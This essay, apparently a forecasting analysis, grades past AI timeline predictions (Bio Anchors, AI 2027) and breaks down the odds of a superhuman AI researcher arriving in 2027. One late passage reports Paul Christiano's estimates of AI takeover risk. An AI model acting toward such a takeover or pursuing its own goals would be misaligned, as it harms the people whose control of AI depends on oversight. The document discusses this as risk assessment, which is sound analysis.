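The last 10% covered the possibility that all six were far too low. "Horizon" here means roughly how much experience the model needs before the training process can measure whether a change has improved it. The short horizon ranged from one second to about 17 minutes, and the long one from 12 days to 32 years.

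For the second question, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. Cotra also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. The result was an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median that Cotra rounded to 2050.

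Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, checks these inputs against the outcomes. Cotra was close on how fast spending would grow and prices would fall, and so more or less predicted the boom in data centres. The central assumption, that larger training runs would keep producing better AI without a wholly new method, has also held up. But Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, while the true figure was about 200%, according to the retrospective. Over ten years, efficiency would grow 14-fold at the first rate and 59,000-fold at the second.

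Cotra based the 30% mainly on one study of image recognition, in which efficiency had grown 44-fold in seven years, or about 70% a year. She lowered the rate because researchers can improve a narrow benchmark directly, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. On a logarithmic scale, that adjustment accounts for about a third of the error. The rest came from relying on an old image task on which researchers had already made the easy gains. Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the least-researched input.

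According to the retrospective, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year with the smaller errors included, whereas Cotra had expected 3.6-fold. GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train, so a model needing 10^35 would require a trillion times as much compute. Growth of that size takes about 22 years at the expected rate and 12 at the actual one. Cotra also expected growth to slow after 2025, which made the median forecast even later.

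At Cotra's growth rate, a tenfold error in the computation needed moves the forecast date by less than two years, and even the 100,000-fold gap between the short and long horizons moves it by only about nine. Yet critics often attacked the anchors, which look much stranger than the growth rates. The blogger Nostalgebraist came closer to the real problem, objecting that the elaborate model depended on one or two rough guesses, and mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside.

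The retrospective probably gives this one input too much of the blame. It relies on a 2025 recalculation of Davidson's later model, which had similar inputs, and reports that up-to-date figures move that model's date for AGI to 2030. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which appears to be that recalculation, finds that faster growth alone moves the date only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change comes from reducing the computation needed from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32, based on the judgment that the AI of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

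In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra found that the report's starting point was wrong too, because a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as the report had assumed. By then Cotra's median had moved to about 2040, partly because automating AI research now seemed enough to transform the world, which is easier than automating most of science.

Nobody can score the 2050 median yet, because transformative AI has not arrived. The median looks too late because its inputs were wrong and most current forecasts are earlier, though those forecasts could also be wrong. Scoring the premises also changes how much credit the critics deserve. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected AI well before 2050, partly because he thought someone would discover a new paradigm. If AGI arrives in 2030 through larger training runs and steady improvements, he will have been right about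 the timing but wrong about the new paradigm.

Karnofsky reads the report more generously in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Training one enormous model with known methods is a brute-force route, so the report could be treated as a rough upper limit on how long transformative AI will take. On that reading, an early arrival would not be surprising. But the report also gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, and that forecast will get a Brier score of 0.85 if it arrives by then. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out that the report's model used single values for inputs such as algorithmic progress where it needed ranges, which is partly why it gave too little probability to early dates.

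Nostalgebraist could find the weak input in Cotra's forecast only because Cotra had published it, along with a frank note about how little work had gone into it. A guess of 2050 with no published inputs would have been just as wrong and much harder to correct. That is a reason to publish such estimates, although *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* argues that nobody should publish one that needs as many caveats as Cotra's.

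### The AI Futures Project's record

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who missed the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. This is impressive, but the blog's writer, Scott Alexander, co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, and the verdict is an overall impression, not a score. People also remember this scenario because it did well, and some forecasts do well by chance. If 64 people each make six guesses at even odds, on average one will get all six right.

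*AI 2027* contained more numbers, and its authors graded them in February 2026. These are some of the results from AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026):

| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score by mid-year on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
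| Leading company worth $500 billion | by June | by October |
| Leading company's advantage over rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The 65% depends on how they averaged. Counting each of the 15 numerical predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. But seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the group averaged by category instead. It reasoned that forecasters are less sure what a given amount of computing power will achieve than how much there will be.

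The forecast dates depend on which pace figure is used. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. If progress since the paper's publication in April 2025 runs at 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 84%, it would happen between about May 2027 and July 2028. After allowing for slower growth in chips and staff, the group itself estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030.

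Two of the grades also depended on the baseline the group used. METR's time horizon at 80% success had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the model behind *AI 2027*, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the group's original published graph, which contained an error. The measured gain in research speed was behind schedule mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when the scenario began.

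Stretching the scenario in this way assumes that its later stages will fall behind in the same proportion as its early ones. The predictions for 2025 were mostly about benchmarks, revenue and chips, so they could not test the disputed part of the scenario, in which AI takes over research and progress accelerates sharply.

In August 2026, the group regraded the scenario and put the pace at 70–90%. It had removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, so the higher figure does not reliably show that progress sped up. The group also recorded some clear misses. China had apparently not merged its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, and a survey measure of public concern about AI had not moved towards the predicted level.

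Wrong details in the AI 2027 scenario do little damage to its main claim. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls giving only about a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the scenario's AI develops. Correct details about 2025 also do little to support its claim about 2027.

### Good updating or an unstable method?

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates often and has published the history of both forecasters' median dates for AGI. In the recent entries, AGI means top-expert-dominating AI. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the group reported in its April update.

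| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The forecast dates for an automated coder, an easier milestone than AGI, moved earlier by a similar amount in April, from late 2029 to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and from early 2032 to mid-2030 for Lifland. Readers of a headline that compared Kokotajlo's earlier forecast of 2028 for AGI with his April forecast of 2028 for an automated coder would wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

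Good forecasters change their minds when they learn something, but revisions that are predictable or too large are a bad sign. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. Someone who can tell which way their next revision will go should make it now, so this run suggests that Lifland was updating too slowly, though new evidence may simply have favored an earlier date each time. Cotra wrote in 2022 that one cause of slow updating is the incentive to make small revisions, since large ones make a forecaster's earlier views look less reasonable.

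There is also a test for revisions that are too large. If a forecaster gives an event probability p and updates correctly until the outcome is known, then on average:

sum of squared changes in the probability = p × (1 − p)

If a forecaster starts at 50%, the squared changes in their probability should total 0.25 on average. A swing of 20 percentage points adds 0.04, so about six such swings add up to that total. A forecaster who goes well over it on many questions is overreacting to news. Outsiders could apply this test to the AI Futures Project if each update gave the probability of an automated coder by the same fixed date.

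Without those numbers, the stated reasons are the best guide. The December 2025 forecast gave later dates more because the model had changed than because of new evidence about AI, so changes to the method could move the forecast by several years. In April, the AI Futures Project mostly cited new evidence. METR had revised its measurements and tested newer models, and Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Anthropic's revenue had also kept growing about tenfold a year.

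Even then, part of the change came from judgment. Kokotajlo was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and reduced his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, which at the new pace accounts for about six months of the total shift of roughly a year and a half.

In August the dates moved slightly earlier again. Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident after noticing that three ways of estimating the date, based on time horizons, AI's effect on programmers' speed, and revenue, gave almost the same answer. But the same people had chosen the inputs for all three, and they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views. All the forecasters also assumed in August that nobody would slow AI down, which only some of them had done before, so part of the shift may come from answering a different question.

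These revisions are small compared with the group's stated uncertainty. Lifland's December forecast for an automated coder had a 10th percentile of mid-2027 and a 90th percentile of 2085, so moving the median by eighteen months should rarely change anyone's plans. In August, Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, put the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, which readers will be able to score when those dates arrive. Halstead thought the model's own figures, 70% and nearly 90%, were too confident.

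### Too slow and too fast

Forecasters with excellent general records have badly underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament on existential risks, the median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median subject expert expected it in 2030. AI models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

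People who follow AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts from a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
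| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on two benchmarks, too optimistic about one and too pessimistic about two. They also expected far too little revenue and too much public concern, so enthusiasm alone doesn't explain their errors.

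A forecast can also fail because its measure stops working. Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon for the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By March, Cotra guessed that the real answer would be over 100 hours. But METR's measurements are unreliable at that length, so we may never be able to score the original forecast properly.

Dario Amodei's best-known prediction is hard to score. In 2025 he expected AI to be writing 90% of code between June and September, and perhaps essentially all of it by about March 2026. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research judged that the first part had not come true, but noted that the situation was complicated. In January 2026, the head of Anthropic's coding product said that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated (Observer, 2026). Anthropic's own figure for May was more than 80%, so the two figures must measure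 different things, and neither covers programmers outside Anthropic.

The share of code written by AI is also weak evidence for the premise that AI is speeding up research. Anthropic's staff reported working only 20–40% faster when AI was probably already writing most of the code they added.

Anthropic's larger prediction, of "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, is still unresolved. In late 2025 Greenblatt gave it a 6% chance, taking it to mean AI that could automate virtually all AI research and most other remote scientific and office work. Greenblatt proposed counting the prediction as false if AI obviously could do none of this by the start of July 2027. If Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, as Greenblatt supposed, a failure would be only 1.9 times as likely under Greenblatt's forecast as under Anthropic's, while a success would be 8.3 times as likely under Anthropic's.

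Greenblatt also worked out that, if Anthropic was right, AI would complete most engineering tasks that take a person many months by September 2026. In October, OpenAI's agents were completing only 35% of research tasks that take four to eight hours. The gap is very large, although these are different tasks at a different company.

Greenblatt also greatly underestimated progress on the kind of task METR measures. To argue that Anthropic's date was too early, Greenblatt extended METR's trend to a 16-hour horizon at the end of 2026, but METR estimated at least that for a model it tested in the spring. The 6% may still prove to have been a good forecast, but the extended trend was one of the main arguments for it.

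Sceptics have made mistakes of the same kind. Late in 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus declared victory over *AI 2027* after Kokotajlo said that AGI now looked more likely around 2030. Marcus titled his article *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, but he treated the scenario as refuted and called it a fantasy. He added that AGI was not coming in 2027 or during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.

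Marcus's evidence was a forecaster's change of opinion, which could reverse. He wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade, but by April Kokotajlo's median had returned to about mid-2029. Progress at 65% of the predicted pace also hardly refutes the prediction, because someone who had expected AI to stall in 2025 would have been much further off. Marcus may still be right about 2027. He gave no probability, but his phrase "never was" coming suggests near-certainty, which would score very badly if he is wrong.

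### What a track record adds

People who disagree about the distant future are often similarly accurate about the near future. In the survey of 421 people, those who expected machines to outperform all workers by 2030 and those who expected it later scored about equally well on their forecasts for 2025. People can agree about next year's benchmark results but disagree about what they mean. Ege Erdil, for example, has argued for timelines of several decades mainly because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close full automation is.

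Before giving a forecaster credit for a correct prediction, a reader should find out what the forecaster's opponents predicted. If both sides gave the result a 70% chance, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the result favours neither. *AI 2027* deserves some credit for describing coding agents that companies would find useful but unreliable, and much less for saying that AI companies would train models to follow written rules, which they were already doing when it came out.

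It is easier to learn from a past forecast when each of its claims is graded separately. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, and finds three major claims on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong claim was that open-source models would fade. That error barely affects the essay's argument about the speed of progress, but it weakens the argument that a few American companies could keep the technology to themselves. The scorecard also states in advance what evidence would change each grade.

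A forecaster's good record is most useful when a premise rests on judgment that outsiders cannot check, such as how much better AI will get at choosing experiments. When the evidence is public, readers can check it themselves, and the forecaster's reputation should count for little. Past errors can also show which inputs need wider ranges. Someone using a model like Cotra's today could run it with algorithmic progress ranging from 70% a year to 900%, the highest of the recent estimates for AI software, to see how much of the disagreement about dates comes from that input.

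## How would one evaluate the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027?

In August 2026, Kokotajlo was the most bullish of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, and he saw only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues announced that they all now thought one would probably arrive in 2027. People who have read the same evidence disagree.

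### The claim

The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a more exact version might be: "If no government or leading company deliberately slows AI development much, there is a better than even chance that some AI company will have a superhuman AI researcher by 31 December 2027."

Even this version is hard to check. The milestone depends on whether a company would rather rely on automated researchers than on the best human ones, but no company will face that choice, so someone with inside access would have to judge which it would prefer. The AI could also exist for months before the public heard of it. Nobody has said how much slowing is "substantial". Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that Anthropic has already taken some steps on its own to control the pace of development, and it is unclear whether they count.

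The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. An AI that good could also do AI research, so a forecaster who gives TED-AI 65% has to give the superhuman researcher at least 65%. Someone who gives TED-AI 50% and the researcher 70% is assuming a 71% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028 if the researcher does.

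### How the forecasters reached 2027

METR's report influenced the forecasters more than any other source. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about 1.9 times as fast as before and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. The increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the forecast, the forecasters' reconstruction of *AI 2027* reaches that speed around April 2027. Reality would then be about five months ahead of the scenario.

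The forecasters extended the evidence in several ways:

| Method | What it extends or assumes | Date of the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | Runs of the group's model that match the 1.7-fold effect | February 2027 |
| Research taste | The recent pace of AI progress, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | How much more each point on the capabilities index adds to research | July or December 2027 |
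| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures on how much of each research task AI does | late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Better software alone is enough to sustain an acceleration | some time in 2027 |
| Staff uplift | Employees' estimates of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |

Most of these methods depend on data from Anthropic, directly or through METR, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among six independent estimates would be. Davidson's model also gives its date only if software progress can sustain its own acceleration, which is one of the main points in dispute.

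Interpreting the staff figures also took a lot of judgment. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* noted that Anthropic's surveys showed coding uplift rising from 1.25-fold to fourfold in seven months. The gain over working without AI had grown from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to about three and a half months because the newest model was above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who expected slower growth.

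The filtered model gives the earliest date. The forecasters kept only the runs in which AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. Fewer than 4% of runs had reached that speedup with Kokotajlo's August settings, which were the most aggressive. Runs that pass such a filter tend to combine several fast assumptions, which also affect the rest of the run. When the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, the date moved later.

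The low probability that the August model gave this result is also a reason to doubt the result. Suppose METR would report an effect this large 60% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. Someone who fully trusted the model would start with a 4% credence that the effect was real, and METR's report would raise it only to 20%. The forecasters concluded instead that their model was wrong, though they could not establish which part. One possible error is the assumption in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) that AI speeds up research only modestly before it can do all the coding.

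### The premises

The forecast depends on five premises:

1. Anthropic's progress has really sped up, in abilities that matter for research.
2. AI causes most of the speedup.
3. The faster pace lasts through 2027 without running into a bottleneck.
4. AI matches the best human researchers in research taste by the end of 2027, and can do all the coding.
5. Nobody slows development much.

The probability ranges below are illustrative. Each assumes that the earlier premises are true, as the chain rule requires.

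The best evidence for the acceleration is that Anthropic's index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. But 凤凰网 reports that when METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the speedup ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold. The index also consists mostly of tasks that are easy to score, and OpenAI's data on its own research tasks show much less progress in reliability. There is good evidence that something sped up, but only fair evidence that research ability did. A range of 70–90% seems reasonable.

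METR's inside access is the best reason to think AI is the main cause. Its interviews also suggest how this could work. One researcher used to need a day or two just to write and launch an experiment, and now tries more ideas because AI does that part. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes the best argument against this explanation, although Tadepalli's earlier check had supported METR. It points out that METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but not computing power for experiments. Anthropic probably bought more computing power for experiments than usual, because faster researchers can make use of more experiments.

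Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's model of AI progress to show how much this could matter. If C is computing power for experiments as a multiple of its usual trend, and X is how many times as fast staff work, Tadepalli's figures fit this version of the formula:

speed of AI progress = ⅔ × X^0.55 × C^0.45 + ⅓

Doubling C alone makes progress 1.24 times as fast. Staff would have to work 4.7 times as fast to explain a 1.9-fold pace with C at its usual level, but only 2.7 times as fast if C has doubled.

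Tadepalli had earlier accepted that AI might make Anthropic's staff seven times as fast, but later noticed this implies that the company should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, before giving up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that a team would give up 40% of its staff, or 30% of its computing power, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies staff work only 1.3 times as fast as they would with GPT-5.2. The speedup compared with having no AI is higher, since GPT-5.2 was already useful, and Anthropic may get more out of AI than OpenAI does. But the answers make a sevenfold gain hard to believe.

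The public evidence is stronger for the claim that AI causes a good part of the acceleration than for the claim that it causes most of it. The range here is 50–85%.

The best reason to expect the pace to last is that METR found no bottleneck within the next 12 months. The forecast needs only about another year at roughly the present speed, not runaway growth. The main reason for doubt is that progress is getting more expensive. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises an argument by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last. Rising costs would probably take more than a year to stop a company whose revenue is growing quickly, so the evidence for this premise is fairly good. Its probability range is 60–85%.

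A deliberate slowdown depends on political choices, which trends do little to predict. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed with it. A company can easily state its support without acting on it, and each has reason to fear that its rivals will carry on. But companies and governments would be more likely to act if they could see a superhuman researcher coming, so the probability of no substantial slowdown should be lower given the other four premises than without them. The forecasters themselves are calling for a pause, and if people listen, the forecast will help to prevent what it predicts. A range of 75–90% for no substantial slowdown is little more than a guess.

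### Does research taste improve like everything else?

An AI that writes perfect code could still waste a company's computing power on bad experiments. Computing power limits how many large experiments a company can run, so progress depends heavily on choosing the right ones and understanding the results. The forecasters therefore treat this skill, research taste, as the main one AI has to acquire after coding.

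Their simplest method assumes that taste improves in step with AI progress in general, so one can extend it as a straight line. The date depends on where the line starts and how steep it is. In the median run of the filtered model, AI has the taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. If taste follows a bell curve, the best researcher in a thousand is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and AI would have to gain about 0.2 standard deviations a month to reach that level by the end of 2027. At half that rate, it would get there in spring 2029. If it started one standard deviation below the median but improved at the full rate, it would get there in spring 2028.

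Nobody has published a measurement that settles either number. Anthropic's test of research judgment doesn't settle them, because it compared AI only with decisions that researchers got wrong. The evaluations that AI designed for METR were poor, which suggests a starting point well below the best people, at least for that kind of work.

The best argument that AI's research taste will improve quickly comes from mathematics. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Noahpinion, observes that AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Patel thinks AI research is similar because much of it consists of easy discoveries that nobody has had the patience to pursue. If so, AI might not need excellent taste. A company could have a thousand agents test a thousand mediocre ideas and keep whatever worked, and it might prefer that to a small team of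 brilliant people.

This works best where failed attempts take little time and computing power. A computer can check a proof quickly, and many ideas about training can be tested on small models. But an idea that only helps the largest models may take weeks to test on expensive chips, so a company can't afford to try a thousand of them. An AI also gets far less practice at such decisions than at writing proofs. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Paul Christiano, who helped invent training AI from human feedback, accepts that machine learning is "messier" than mathematics and has more computing bottlenecks. He still expects similar gains to be possible, partly because AI companies are putting so much money and attention into automating their own research.

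The evidence for and against this premise is weak. AI's progress in mathematics shows that it can go from poor to superhuman in a field within a few years, but not that its research taste will do so in the next thirteen months. Readers who accept that AI is speeding up research and that the pace will last could still reasonably give this premise a probability anywhere from 20% to 75%.

### Multiplying it through

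The superhuman researcher could arrive even if one of the first three premises is false. If extra chips and staff caused most of the acceleration, progress might still be fast enough, because the straight-line estimate for taste uses the recent pace regardless of its cause. Another company might also build the researcher first, or a new training method might suddenly improve taste. The table includes a separate probability for these routes.

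| Illustrative probabilities | Sceptical reader | Sympathetic reader |
|---|---|---|
| The acceleration is real and relevant | 70% | 90% |
| AI causes most of it | 50% | 85% |
| It lasts through 2027 | 60% | 85% |
| All three of these | 21% | 65% |
| AI matches the best researchers in time, if all three hold | 20% | 75% |
| AI matches them in time, if at least one fails | 5% | 30% |
| Superhuman researcher in 2027, without a slowdown | 8% | 59% |
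| Nobody slows development much | 75% | 90% |
| Superhuman researcher in 2027, if a slowdown would prevent it | 6% | 53% |

The figures to compare with the published forecast are 8% and 59%, because the forecasters assumed no slowdown.

Research taste accounts for most of the difference between the sympathetic reader's forecast and the sceptic's. Adopting the sceptic's doubts about whether the acceleration is real would lower the sympathetic reader's estimate from 59% to 53%. Doubts about whether it will last would lower the 59% to 51%, and doubts about its cause would lower it to 47%. But adopting the sceptic's two figures for matching the best researchers would lower it to 15%. Both figures have to change together because every route to the milestone requires AI to replace the judgment of top researchers somehow.

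The sceptic's forecast also depends more on taste than on the acceleration. Becoming as confident as the sympathetic reader about the acceleration, its cause and its duration would raise it only from 8% to 15%, while keeping those doubts but becoming as optimistic about taste would raise it to 39%. METR's report is mostly about the acceleration, so it doesn't address much of the disagreement.

The size of this effect depends on the ranges, and the range for taste is the widest because there is the least evidence about it. Someone convinced that taste rises with the capabilities index would use a much narrower range and then care most about what causes the acceleration.

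TED-AI needs one more premise, that AI would go from research to all white-collar work by the end of 2027. Tadepalli objects that METR's report contains no evidence about this step. People who expect slow progress often argue that AI will need data from fields outside AI research, and that collecting it takes time. If the sympathetic reader gives this step 70% and the sceptic 20%, their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 are 41% and under 2%. The sympathetic reader's figure is within the forecasters' range of 35–65%.

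### How others judged the same evidence

Ajeya Cotra reached a similar conclusion a few days before the forecasters did. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026), the simplest extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, which is a stronger condition than the current pace continuing.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. He largely accepts that AI is speeding up research, but he doubts the timing because a small change in how fast progress accelerates can move the date a lot. He also thinks other people have revised their views too much. In *AI #194*, he writes that there has been "too much updating", partly because people had ignored earlier evidence.

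Bayes' rule gives some support to this complaint. In spring 2026, Greenblatt gave full automation of AI research a little under a 30% chance by the end of 2028, as Redwood Research reported. Suppose someone with that view put half of that probability, or 15%, before 2028. To reach even odds for 2027, they would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5.7. But AI would probably also be speeding up research in late 2026 if the milestone were coming in 2029 or 2031, so METR's report can hardly be nearly six times as probable if the milestone is coming in 2027 as it is otherwise. A ratio of 3 is easier to defend, and would bring someone who started at 25% to even odds. Lifland and colleagues also had other evidence.

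Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow a government will exist within a year. Such an AI could presumably do AI research too, so his chance of a superhuman researcher by November 2027 should be at least about a third. He thinks it more likely than Lifland and colleagues do that research will take longer to automate than mathematics did, or that the later steps will take longer.

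Christiano's best-known estimates are about the risk of an AI takeover. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said there was a high risk of a takeover within three years. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, put the chance at roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. These estimates also depend on whether people can control the AI, so they don't give a date for automated research. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself.

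Others revised their forecasts less. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He mainly disputes that the acceleration is relevant, because he distrusts benchmarks. Naam also disputes its relevance, and expects diminishing returns to keep it from lasting.

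Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says he has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness at work. This is closest to a doubt about models' research taste, since good researchers develop their judgment largely by learning on the job.

Tadepalli disputes what caused the acceleration and whether it extends from AI research to other fields. He also points out that Google DeepMind caught up with the leaders with its Gemini 4 models, although its reported results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If AI were already the decisive advantage in research, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. But DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models, and its catching up doesn't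 show what caused Anthropic's speedup.

### What to watch for in 2027

| Premise | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| The acceleration is real and relevant | Agents reach an 80% time horizon of several hours on OpenAI's own research tasks | That horizon stays under an hour while benchmark scores keep rising |
| AI causes most of it | Progress speeds up most in the kinds of research where AI helps most | Progress follows computing power for experiments, however much AI helps |
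| It lasts | Anthropic's index gains about 14 points in six months | The index gains about 7 points, its old pace |
| Research taste improves in time | Experiments that AI chooses turn out as well as those the best researchers choose | AI still needs people to pick out its few good ideas |
| Nobody slows development | Congress and the companies leave the pace alone | A law or an agreement limits large training runs or research by AI |

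The test of taste would be the most valuable, and a company could run it now. Its best researchers and its best AI would each propose experiments on the same problem. The company would run a random sample from both lists, and judges would rate the results without knowing who had proposed each experiment. Repeating this every few months would show how fast AI was improving and roughly when it would catch up. A company might keep the results secret, but the outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could at least report whether AI was catching up.

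OpenAI's question about giving up staff is also worth repeating, using the same older model for comparison each time. If the median answer rose from 40% of staff to 90% by mid-2027, OpenAI would be getting close to the kind of choice that defines the milestone. A median still near 40% would be strong evidence against reaching the milestone that year, at least at OpenAI.

Some impressive events should change the estimate very little. Erdil expects that within a year AI will beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, presumably expects this too, and if so, these events can't help decide between their forecasts.

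Time passing without the milestone is also evidence. Suppose someone gives 2027 a 59% chance, with 20 of those percentage points before July. If they are confident in July that no company has reached the milestone, their chance for the rest of the year should be 39/80, or about 49%. The filtered model would lose credibility soonest because its median is February.

If 2027 ends without a superhuman researcher or a slowdown, that outcome will have been 2.2 times as probable on the sceptical reader's figures as on the sympathetic reader's. If a superhuman researcher arrives, that outcome will have been about seven times as probable on the sympathetic reader's figures. Mowshowitz warns that some people will treat a quiet 2027 as discrediting everyone who took the possibility seriously. A ratio of 2.2 doesn't justify that conclusion. The forecasters could make the result easier to interpret by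 saying now what would count as a substantial slowdown. Otherwise, if the milestone is missed, people could argue afterwards about whether a three-month delay at one company counted as one.
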